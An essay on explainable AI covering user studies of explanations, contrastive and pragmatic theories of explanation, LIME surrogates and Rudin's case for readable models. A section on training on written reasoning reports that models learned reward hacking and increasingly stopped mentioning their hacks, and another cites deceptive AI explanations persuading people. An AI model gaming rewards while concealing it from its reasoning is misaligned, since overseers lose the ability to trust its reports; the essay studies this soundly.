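A better test is to give people explanations and see what they can do afterwards. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people with university degrees to predict how an AI would classify wiggly curves. Each curve contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap was meant to highlight the part that the classification depended on. The researchers used no real AI and instead built the curves and set the classifications themselves, so they knew exactly how correct each heatmap was.

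Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. They could expect to get half right by guessing.

| Overlap between heatmap and decisive part | Average correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Heatmaps with overlaps of 70 and 55 per cent lowered accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with fully correct ones. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Every group saw heatmaps, so the study does not show how people would have done without them.

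Scores varied widely among the 51 people who saw the fully correct heatmaps, which the average does not show. Of these, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others were close to guessing. So correct explanations were not enough for most participants, even after 20 rounds of practice. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were hardly better than chance.

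Someone who thinks explanation is enough for understanding could object that these people never had the whole explanation. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered.

That objection doesn't apply to an older set of experiments, in which some participants saw the complete formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the flat. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. For ordinary flats, all the versions made the same predictions after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

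In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were better than everyone else at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no formula, though the researchers noticed this second result only when they went back over their data. Both formulas were complete, and on a deductive account of explanation each explains its predictions equally well, but the eight-input formula seems to have made the model harder for people to predict.

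The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how odd the combination was, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, although one would expect the formula to help them notice the error. A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result.

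Lack of attention probably explains this. In the third experiment, people estimated each price themselves before seeing the model's, and those who saw the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual flats, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Some participants may have been able to work out what the formula did with a third bathroom but never thought to do so, which suggests that people can have an explanation and the skill to use it, yet not use it when it matters.

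### What the tests measure

Even a good result in such an experiment needs careful interpretation. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note that only 7 per cent of papers proposing methods for counterfactuals, a popular kind of explanation, test them on people. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI. One group got no explanation, another got scores for how much each fact about the house mattered, and two got counterfactuals, which describe how the house would have to differ for the AI to give a different price. One of these two groups got a single alternative, and the other got a range of values for each fact.

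People who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than people with no explanation. Röber and colleagues interpret this as better understanding of the AI. But everyone could see the AI's price while making their own estimate, and the AI tended to be more accurate than the participants. People who moved their estimates towards the AI's would have improved without understanding it any better.

The next part of the experiment supports this suspicion. Participants saw new houses without the AI's price or an explanation and had to guess the AI's price. None of the groups that had seen explanations did significantly better than the group that had not. Yet when people later chose between their own estimate and the AI's, those who had seen ranges chose the AI's more often than those who had seen no explanation, as long as they had all the facts about the house. The explanations seem to have made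 them more willing to rely on the AI but no better at predicting it.

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, also suggest that explanations add little to performance. According to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), people do better with an AI's advice and explanations than with no support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, reached similar conclusions for classification tasks. These results matter to a company that wants better decisions, but they are weak evidence about understanding, because people can copy good advice without understanding it.

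Asking people to predict the model's output is more informative. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, she changes an input so that the output will be different. The second is closer to Woodward's idea of an explanation, because it tests whether she knows what the output depends on. The employee who memorised 100 loan decisions would do perfectly in forward simulation if the examiner used only those cases. He could even pass a counterfactual test by recalling a similar applicant whom the program approved.

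People can therefore predict an output without knowing why it occurs. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted well from fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known more than they could put into words, since bumps in a random curve are hard to describe. Others may have learned to read the heatmap without forming a correct idea of what the AI was doing.

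Noticing a mistake tests a different ability, because the invented flat looks wrong to anyone who knows about flats, and they could correct the model's price without knowing how the model arrived at it. Predicting which flats the model will misprice requires combining knowledge of flats with knowledge of the model. Such predictions would be a much better sign of understanding, but none of these experiments asked for them directly. Röber and colleagues came closest when they let people choose between their own estimate and the AI's, but how often people chose the AI doesn't show whether they chose it for the right houses.

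### Explanations that please or persuade

People don't always give explanations to help others understand. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) points out that if an explanation is meant to create trust, persuading someone that a decision was correct may matter more than telling them its true cause.

Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, gives the example of Amazon telling shoppers that they are seeing a product because people who bought one item also bought another. If the purpose is to sell more, Amazon can try several explanations and keep whichever sells most. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model, so the model's opacity is no obstacle. But the same explanation achieves very little if the purpose is to help shoppers understand the recommendations.

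Explanations can also make people believe things that are false. In an experiment with 1,192 participants, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than deceptive verdicts alone, and even more than honest explanations. People did find explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons, so they were not accepting just anything. But an explanation can be logical and still start from a false premise. (The explanations in this experiment were for claims such as news headlines, and people might be more or less gullible about explanations of a model.)

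A true explanation can still mislead. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh 2024), a chapter in Durán and Pozzi's volume, is about *recourse explanations*, which tell people what they could feasibly do to get a different decision. A model usually allows many such explanations, and whoever chooses among them can pick the one that serves their own interests.

The toy lender can tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with only two missed payments, or with an income of 45,000. Suppose its formula also gave points for savings held with the lender. "Move your savings to us" might then be an equally true explanation, and a much more profitable one for the lender. The applicant could grasp it fully, predict correctly that moving her savings would get her the loan, and tell a researcher that the explanation was helpful. She would understand one way to change the decision,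 but she would not know that the lender had left out the others, or that her missed payments had lowered her score the most. The explanation would still succeed by the measures used in the kind of user studies described above.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations of AI decisions to aim at understanding. That aim would rule out choosing an explanation because it is profitable, but a lender would still have to decide how much a loan applicant needs to understand.

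### How much is enough?

Sullivan argues that whether an explanation is enough for understanding depends partly on what is at stake. She starts from the idea that people understand something better the more questions they can answer about what would have happened if things had been different. We say that someone understands, without qualification, once they can answer enough of these questions, but how many is enough varies. A neighbour may need to know only that faulty wiring burned a house down, while a fire marshal should also know why the wiring was faulty.

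Many recommendation programs group similar users and suggest what others in the group liked. Sullivan thinks "users like you also enjoyed this article" is enough for a reader to understand why she is seeing a news story. It isn't enough when a similar program recommends a doctor, because a mistake could lead to the patient's death.

How much a person needs to know to understand a result depends on their circumstances too. Sullivan imagines two people, Zoe and Thijs, who get flat recommendations from a program with the explanation "users like you". Zoe needs a flat quickly and knows that such programs can discriminate by race or nationality. Thijs has six months to find one and no reason to fear discrimination. According to Sullivan, Zoe has to know more than Thijs about how the program decides who is "like" her to count as understanding her recommendations.

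Sullivan is clearly right that Zoe has a stronger reason than Thijs to want more information. It is less clear that she understands less than he does if they know the same things about the program. One could say that they understand it equally well but Zoe needs to understand it better. On that view, a lender and a regulator could agree on how much a refused applicant understands from a letter about missed payments, and still disagree about whether the lender owes her more information.

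## How the question asked decides which explanation is appropriate

The explanation a lender owes an applicant depends on her question. "Missed payments" is a reasonable answer if she wants to know what counted against her. It helps much less if she wants to know whether to apply again next month, and not at all if she wants to know why the lender uses a program that penalizes missed payments so heavily.

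An explanation is *appropriate* if its explanans (what does the explaining) fits a precisely stated explanandum (what is to be explained). This requirement is separate from being true or easy to understand. Suppose a loan applicant asks what the program that assessed their application would do with a different one. "People who have missed payments default more often" may be true and is easy to understand, but it doesn't answer the question because it describes borrowers rather than the program.

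The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson points out that an explanation is always of a phenomenon, never of an object or a system, so "explaining the brain" can only be short for explaining the many phenomena the brain is involved in. Thompson adds, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, that whether something is a black box depends on what people want to know about it. For example, researchers can train a network to classify sounds and then use it to predict activity in the brain's hearing areas. Such a network can predict this activity better than models designed by hand around particular features of sound. This is useful for anyone asking how strongly a brain area will respond. But critics who ask which features the area uses complain that the network is now a second thing nobody understands, although the researchers can read every number in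 it.

### Interpretability types

Räz sorts requests for explanation by the parts of machine learning that do the explaining and the part that people want explained. He calls each combination an *interpretability type* and writes it like this, with the arrow meaning "explains":

explanans type → explanandum type

He borrows the idea from mathematics, where people define a function by first stating its inputs and outputs. A measure of distance, for instance, takes two points and returns a non-negative number. This doesn't specify which measure of distance it is, but it rules out a great deal. Similarly, an interpretability type doesn't determine an explanation, but it shows what someone needs access to in order to give one.

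*Saliency maps* have the type *M* → *ŷ*, where *ŷ* is a single output, because the software uses the network's weights to calculate which pixels matter most to that output. For the toy lender, the equivalent explanation is that another 10,000 of income would raise the applicant's score by 2 and another missed payment would lower it by 3. People can work this out without knowing how the engineers trained the model. Räz calls explanations that leave out the optimisation procedure *post-optimisation* explanations. They are the only kind available to people who have a finished model but no record of its training.

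Sometimes people don't have the model. Suppose some journalists can send applications to the lender but can't see its formula. They make up applicants, which gives them new data *D′*, and look for a pattern in the decisions. This has the type {*D′*, *F*} → *F*. For incomes of 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 60,000, they find that the program allows at most 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 missed payments. They could correctly guess that it allows two missed payments for every 30,000 of income. But they could never tell whether the weights are 2 and −3 or 4 and −6, because both pairs lead to the same decisions.

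*F* is on both sides of the arrow here, which looks circular. The journalists use some of the program's decisions to find a general rule that then covers the rest. Someone who thinks an explanation has to mention what produces a pattern would call the rule a description. On Woodward's account, the rule can still explain a particular refusal, because it lets the journalists say what would have happened to a different application.

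Neither the journalists nor someone who has the whole formula can explain why a missed payment counts against an applicant as much as having 15,000 less income. The reason depends on how the engineers fitted the formula, so the explanation must have the type {*M*, *O*} → *F*.

### Training on written reasoning

Google published a good example of this type in October 2026. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Models trained this way often learn shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

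Google analysed a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. Words to do with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

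If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126, so silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to about 80.

The training probably explains the silence. When a grader can read the reasoning, an attempt that mentions a hack is likely to score worse. An attempt avoids this lower score if it doesn't hack or if it hacks without mentioning it, but only the silent hack also earns the reward for hacking, so training would make silent hacks more common. This explanation depends on the model as well as the training procedure, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the solution, and training can change one without changing the other. Someone with only the finished model could measure how often it hacks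 silently, but could not learn from that measurement that pressure on the reasoning was the cause.

Google also looked at a comparable run after it had stopped the reasoning from being visible in training, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is fairly strong evidence that the pressure on the reasoning reduced the mentions. It is much weaker evidence about why hacking increased, because the comparison Cheng quotes covers only what the reasoning mentioned, and models can learn to hack just because hacks score well. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore a good answer to the question of why the model stopped mentioning its hacks, but it may not answer why the model hacked more, even though both changes happened in the same run.

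Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to make explanations of this kind more exact. It introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, a question that people have mostly discussed qualitatively. The purpose is practical, because a developer who knows which pressure produced an unwanted trait can remove that pressure from the next run, whereas a saliency map for one bad output doesn't show her what to change.

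### Rather than what?

Two people can ask for the same type of explanation and still want different answers. Räz borrows the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the question is why he ate it and not somebody else, and a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If the stress is on "apple", a good answer might be that there was also pie but Adam is watching his diet. The stress indicates which alternative, or *contrast*, the speaker has in mind.

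Räz then discusses five questions, numbered Q4 to Q8, that someone might ask about a model's output. The refused applicant could ask the toy lender all of them.

| | Her question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 | Why did I get a refusal? | In principle, everything that led to it |
| Q5 | Why did this program refuse me rather than approve me? | It approves only if 2*x* is at least 3*m*, and 8 is less than 9 |
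| Q6 | Which applications close to mine would it approve? | The same income with two missed payments, or an income of 45,000 with three |
| Q7 | Which figures did it use for me? | An income of 40,000 and three missed payments |
| Q8 | Which formula does it use? | Twice the income minus three times the missed payments, with a cut-off at zero |

Q5 and Q6 are narrower versions of Q4. Q5 concerns the whole boundary between approvals and refusals, while Q6 concerns only the part near the applicant. Computer scientists call an answer to Q6 a *counterfactual explanation*, and Räz traces their interest in these to work by Sandra Wachter and colleagues. Räz counts Q6 as a request for an explanation, even though it isn't a why-question, because the answer shows what the decision depends on in cases like the applicant's.

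Miller suggests that all explanations are contrastive. Räz disagrees, and gives Q4 and Q7 as counterexamples. Q7 is only a request for a fact, but that fact partly determines the output. For the woman whose missed payments a clerk entered incorrectly, it is also the most important fact. A defender of Miller could say that she is implicitly contrasting these figures with her real ones. But she may only want to see what the lender has on file, and may not suspect a mistake until she reads the answer.

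Q4 is harder to answer because it is open. Räz replies that a description of the predictor function answers it completely if the question is only about that function and the function is simple. The toy lender's formula also answers Q5, Q6 and every other question about what the program would do with different figures, so anyone who understands it doesn't need a separate list of counterfactuals. Contrast is most useful for large networks. Nobody can understand their full function, but a contrast narrows the question to one that a person can answer.

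### The nearest change

Q6 asks for applications "close to" the applicant's, and the answer depends on the measure of closeness. Two candidates are an application with one fewer missed payment and one with 5,000 more income. In the formula's own units, with income in tens of thousands, the first is a change of 1 and the second a change of 0.5, so the higher income is nearer. If the lender recorded income in thousands instead, the program would make exactly the same decisions, but the income change would be 5 and the missed payment would be nearer.

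Wachter and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies in the data. Suppose incomes typically differ from the median by 10,000, and missed payments by one. The 5,000 change in income then counts as 0.5 and the change of one missed payment counts as 1, so the income change is nearer. But if the applicants mostly have similar jobs, and their incomes typically differ from the median by only 3,000, the same income change counts as about 1.7, and the missed payment is nearer. Her explanation would then depend on who else had applied, even though the program used only her own details to decide her case.

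A computer could also change both inputs at once. In the formula's own units, the nearest point on the boundary to (4, 3) is the one reached by moving at right angles to the line 2*x* = 3*m*:

*x* = 4 + 2/13 ≈ 4.15 and *m* = 3 − 3/13 ≈ 2.77

This is about 0.28 away, much closer than either of the other changes. It means earning about 41,500 and having missed 2.77 payments, but nobody can miss 2.77 payments. A useful measure therefore has to exclude impossible applications. It probably also has to account for effort, since people who ask Q6 often want to know the easiest way to get a different decision. The applicant may be able to work more hours, but she can't go back and make a payment she missed last year.

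None of these measures is correct for every purpose. But once someone has chosen a measure, arithmetic determines the nearest change, whatever answer the applicant or the lender would prefer.

### What a contrast leaves out

Every answer to Q6 takes the lender's formula as fixed and describes how the applicant could be different. She might reasonably think the formula should change instead.

Suppose the engineers had also fitted a second formula, which approves an applicant if *x* − *m* ≥ 0, and the two formulas were equally accurate on the loans held back for testing. The second would have given her a score of 4 − 3 = 1 and approved her. One important reason for her refusal would then be that somebody picked the first formula. A letter telling her that she would have got the loan with two missed payments would be true and would fully answer Q6, but it would keep her from noticing that somebody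 had chosen between two formulas.

She could find this out by starting with Q8. Once she knows which formula the lender uses, she can ask why it uses that one rather than another. This question is also contrastive, but the contrast is between models, not inputs. Räz adds that the answer to Q8 may be a network no one can follow, even though a model people could follow would have predicted just as well. He thinks this alone may justify challenging the network's decisions. The applicant might also ask about the data, the optimisation procedure, or why a program makes these decisions at all.

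The lender might have had a good reason to prefer the stricter formula, so equal accuracy doesn't show that she should have got the loan. But the lender would have to give that reason, which it doesn't have to do if people only ask how applicants could change. Räz therefore thinks an open question like Q4 is sometimes better than a precise one, because although it may be harder to answer, it doesn't limit in advance which part of the system people may question.

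### When the scoring method does the explaining

Some explanations need to mention something that isn't one of Räz's five parts, namely how researchers score a model.

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each correct answer on a test is ten tokens long, and researchers score the test by *exact match*, which gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

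| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the exact-match score hardly changes, but a smaller rise, from 0.80 to 0.95, lifts the score from 0.11 to 0.60. An extra percentage point of accuracy per token adds about 1.3 points to the score at 0.80 and about 6.3 points at 0.95. If accuracy per token improves steadily with model size, a plot of exact match alone will stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise suddenly.

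An explanation of why the score jumped should include the scoring method, because the network alone doesn't account for the jump. The scoring method doesn't explain why larger models get more tokens right, so that explanation has to come from the model, the data and the training.

People have often confused these two questions in the debate about *emergent abilities*. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks that smaller language models couldn't do and larger ones could, with little sign of the change beforehand. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these sudden improvements came from the scoring method. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the improvement became gradual. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing strict enough scoring methods.

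Later work has shown that scoring can't explain every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used continuous scores. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small networks many times from different random starting points. Some runs learned the task and others failed, and the chance of success changed gradually with size, so anyone who trained only one network of each size could see a leap.

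The question "Are emergent abilities real?" has no single answer, because a leap in a score, a threshold in the loss and a lucky training run are different phenomena. Even a leap that comes entirely from the scoring may matter to people who use a model. If a company needs ten-digit account numbers, an answer with nine correct digits is useless, so exact match is the right score. The smooth curve of per-digit accuracy would still help the company predict when models will be good enough.

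### Can the context make anything an explanation?

The right answer to a request for explanation can depend on the kind of model, what people use it for, who is asking, and why. Räz accepts this, but worries that if the person asking can freely decide what counts as a good answer, explanations will have little to do with the facts.

Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) presents the best-known theory of how explanations depend on context. He argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. On his theory, context settles which fact the question is about (its *topic*), which alternatives the speaker has in mind, and what sort of consideration would count as a reason (the *relevance relation*). Someone who asks "Why did the lender refuse her?" might want to know what the program calculated or what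 the lender was trying to achieve.

Questions also have *presuppositions*, which are claims that every direct answer implies. "Why did my three missed payments count so heavily?" presupposes that the applicant missed three payments. If she missed none, every direct answer would be false, and the lender should tell her that she missed none, which van Fraassen calls a *correction*. A tool that only calculates the weight of the missed payments would hide the clerk's mistake.

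He illustrates the role of context with a story about a tower. A guest at a French country house complains that the tower's long shadow spoils tea on the terrace. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would then have been 175 years old. The height of the tower, the position of the sun and some trigonometry explain the shadow. A housemaid later tells the guest a different story. The Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, built the tower where she died, and made it high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he first declared his love. In her version, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height.

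The second explanation is less of a reversal than it seems. In the housemaid's story, the vow the Chevalier made before building the tower explains its height, and the shadow still depends on the tower. Similarly, if a manager had first decided to refuse people with the applicant's figures and then chosen weights to do so, his decision would explain the weights, rather than the program's later refusals.

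Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raise a more general objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997). If nothing restricts the relevance relation, someone could define one that holds only between the fact that it was Tuesday and the applicant's refusal. Tuesday would then be relevant to her refusal by definition. One could do this with any two truths, so almost anything could explain almost anything. They argue that van Fraassen must either accept this result or add restrictions and face the traditional problems of explanation that he hoped context would solve.

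Cani (2016) replies in *The Pragmatics of explanation* that the objection misunderstands the role of context. Van Fraassen does say that people should judge answers against the part of science they accept as background, which they can't choose freely for each question. Nothing anyone knows about the lender's program suggests that Tuesdays favour refusals. This is a good reason to reject the answer about Tuesday, but it also seems to concede much of what Kitcher and Salmon wanted. If knowledge of the program rules out that answer, then how the program works matters more than the interests of the person asking.

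The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes a harmless way in which explanation can depend on people's interests from a radical one. The harmless one is that people want different things explained, such as the photoelectric effect or why the sun bends starlight, and any theory of explanation can accept this. The radical claim is that, even after someone has fully specified what they want explained, their interests still decide whether a given fact explains it. The entry describes this as a natural reading of van Fraassen. But some cases that seem to support the radical claim only involve an incomplete question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* point out that an explanation may stop seeming to depend on context once someone states the contrast explicitly. Similarly,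 the nearest change for the applicant seems to depend on context only until someone specifies the measure of distance.

Räz reaches a similar conclusion about Q6. People may disagree about what counts as close, but any adequate answer must be based on where the program starts approving applicants. Context helps determine which question the applicant is asking, but the answer depends on the program.

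Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson defend a moderate view they call *explanatory pragmatism*. On their view, explaining something means giving an audience information that helps it draw the inferences it needs for its purposes. A doctor and an engineer may therefore need different explanations of the same medical prediction, but liking an explanation doesn't make it good. The answer about Tuesday fails because it would lead the applicant to expect a loan on Wednesday.

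### Explanations for experts and for everyone else

Two people can also ask the same question, with the same contrast, and need different answers because one of them is an expert. Räz notes that philosophers of science have mostly ignored this because they study the best explanations scientists can give each other.

Räz sees a problem with the natural suggestion that a layperson should get a sketch of the expert's explanation. Suppose the lender used 200 inputs. An expert could work with the full formula, and the applicant would get a letter naming the three inputs that lowered her score most. If the letter doesn't list what it leaves out, it may mislead her. She might fix all three and still be refused because of a fourth. But describing everything it leaves out would make the letter almost as long as the formula.

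He suggests giving people a sketch and an expert who can tell them where it differs from the full explanation in ways that matter for what they want to do. An adviser who knew that the applicant planned to reapply in June could warn her about the fourth input and ignore the other 196. This would work better than a standard letter but cost far more, and a lender that uses a program to save on staff is unlikely to offer it voluntarily.

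The philosopher John Zerilli thinks applicants can often manage with less. They usually need an explanation to tell whether a decision was justified, and people normally justify decisions by citing beliefs and aims. A judge, for example, might justify a lenient sentence by saying she believed the offender was remorseful. Zerilli borrows Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. It is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits.

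The toy lender's program could be explained the same way: it aims to avoid bad loans, and it takes three missed payments on an income of 40,000 as a sign that the applicant won't repay. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that this kind of explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it also fits how the system behaves. It doesn't require a complete account of how the system works, though some cases do need a deeper explanation.

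One such case may be more common than it looks. People sometimes claim that applicants aren't interested in how a model works or how engineers trained it, and Zednik's assignment of questions to different roles is a version of this claim. Räz objects that *M* and *O*, in his notation, can belong on the left of the arrow even for someone who cares only about what is on the right.

Suppose the engineers set the fitting routine to treat one default as ten times as bad as turning away one good customer, and it therefore arrived at a weight of −3. With a ratio of five, it would have arrived at −2, and the applicant's score would have been 8 − 6 = 2, enough for a loan. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims could be the same for both formulas, since both treat missed payments as a sign of risk. The applicant also couldn't learn the ratio by sending in more applications, which would reveal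 only where the boundary is. She needs to know the ratio to argue that the lender is too cautious, even if nothing else about how the routine works interests her.

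## Whether an explanation may simplify or distort the model

A letter that names three of the 200 inputs to a lender's model leaves a lot out, but everything in it may be true. Many explanations of large networks go further and describe the network as something it isn't, such as a short weighted sum.

Räz thinks it is hard for an explanation to avoid simplifying or distorting the model, because it must meet two conflicting demands. People must be able to grasp it, and it must be grounded in fact, which philosophers call *factivity*. The complete history of an output is grounded in fact but too large to grasp. Leaving out irrelevant facts helps, but often too many relevant ones remain. People then turn to *idealisations*, deliberate distortions that make an explanation easier to grasp. Räz accepts these as normal in science, provided people label them. He worries that others drop the labels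 when they repeat the explanation.

### How a local surrogate works

A *surrogate* is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, builds a *local* surrogate, meaning one that only has to match the original near a single case. It works like this:

1. Describe the case in terms people can follow, such as which words a message contains, even if the original model uses something more obscure.
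2. Make many variations of the case, for example by deleting words at random.
3. Run the original model on each variation and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the variations that are closest to the case.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs, using only a limited number of features. The weights are the explanation.

A simplified explanation can reveal serious faults in a model. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and got 94 per cent of the held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

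To see what LIME distorts, take a model that outputs *x* times *y*, such as the floor area of a room *x* metres long and *y* metres wide. Someone wants to explain its output of 6 for a room of 2 by 3, and tries four variations, each a metre longer or shorter in both directions. The areas are 2 (for 1 by 2), 4 (1 by 4), 6 (3 by 2) and 12 (3 by 4). All four are equally close to the original, so they get equal weight, and the weighted sum that fits them best is

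6 + 3(*x* − 2) + 2(*y* − 3).

According to this formula, each extra metre of length adds 3 square metres and each extra metre of width adds 2. It gives 6.5 for a room of 2.1 by 3.1, whose true area is 6.51, and 16 for a room of 4 by 5, whose true area is 20. The error is always (*x* − 2)(*y* − 3), the area of the corner where the extra length meets the extra width. It is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the first room and 2 × 2 = 4 for the second.

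The weights also depend on which variations are sampled. Without the 1 by 4 room, the best fit would give length a weight of 2 and width a weight of 3, which reverses their importance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. LIME normally uses thousands of variations, so sampling is unlikely to distort the weights this much, but more samples can't correct for the missing corner. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that there may be no weighted sum that fits well if the original model is very irregular even close to the case. It suggests measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

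### Rudin's case against surrogates

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that showing how closely a surrogate fits a black box is not enough when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" at least some of the time, because people could use a surrogate in place of the black box if the two always matched.

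This is a good argument about surrogates for a whole model, but not about explanations that cover only part of a model's behavior. For example, "Nobody on 40,000 gets a loan with more than two missed payments" is exactly true of the toy lender, but it couldn't replace the lender's formula.

Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can't trust any of them. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a given case, and reject the explanation if they don't. But agreement on outputs, or *behavioural faithfulness*, doesn't show that the two models reach them for the same reasons.

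Rudin's best example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the program's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after controlling for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. The linear model could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such a model a summary of predictions, not an explanation. The summary might still be enough to find out whether black defendants tend to get higher scores, but it doesn't show how COMPAS calculates them.

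Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one highlighting the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither can explain why a network labelled the photograph "husky" rather than "flute".

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read directly. One of her examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs over 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1 per cent of those facts wrong, independently, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain a mistake. For a program with two inputs, like the toy lender, the figure is 2 per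 cent.

COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, though, because experts designed it by hand. Rudin says it would probably be readable if its owners published it. A 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and on FICO's data readable models did as well as the black boxes.

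She suggests that results like this arise because limited data usually allows many different models to be about equally accurate. If there are enough of these models, at least one is likely to be simple, though finding it may still take a lot of computing and expert time.

Later evidence mostly supports Rudin on data in tables, where each column has a meaning of its own, such as income:

- *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what a complex one adds.
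- *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) discusses additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. They remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but do worse when the outcome depends mainly on how many inputs combine. Neural networks aren't the strongest competition here, since large collections of decision trees generally beat them on tables.
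- Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They didn't include black boxes, but they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Billa and colleagues found large differences among the readable methods when the task was to predict a quantity. Additive models with flexible curves and a method that searches for formulas did best, while plain linear models were near the bottom. So people may have to give up some accuracy to get the most readable models. When the task was a yes-or-no prediction, as in lending, most methods performed similarly and no stable ranking emerged.

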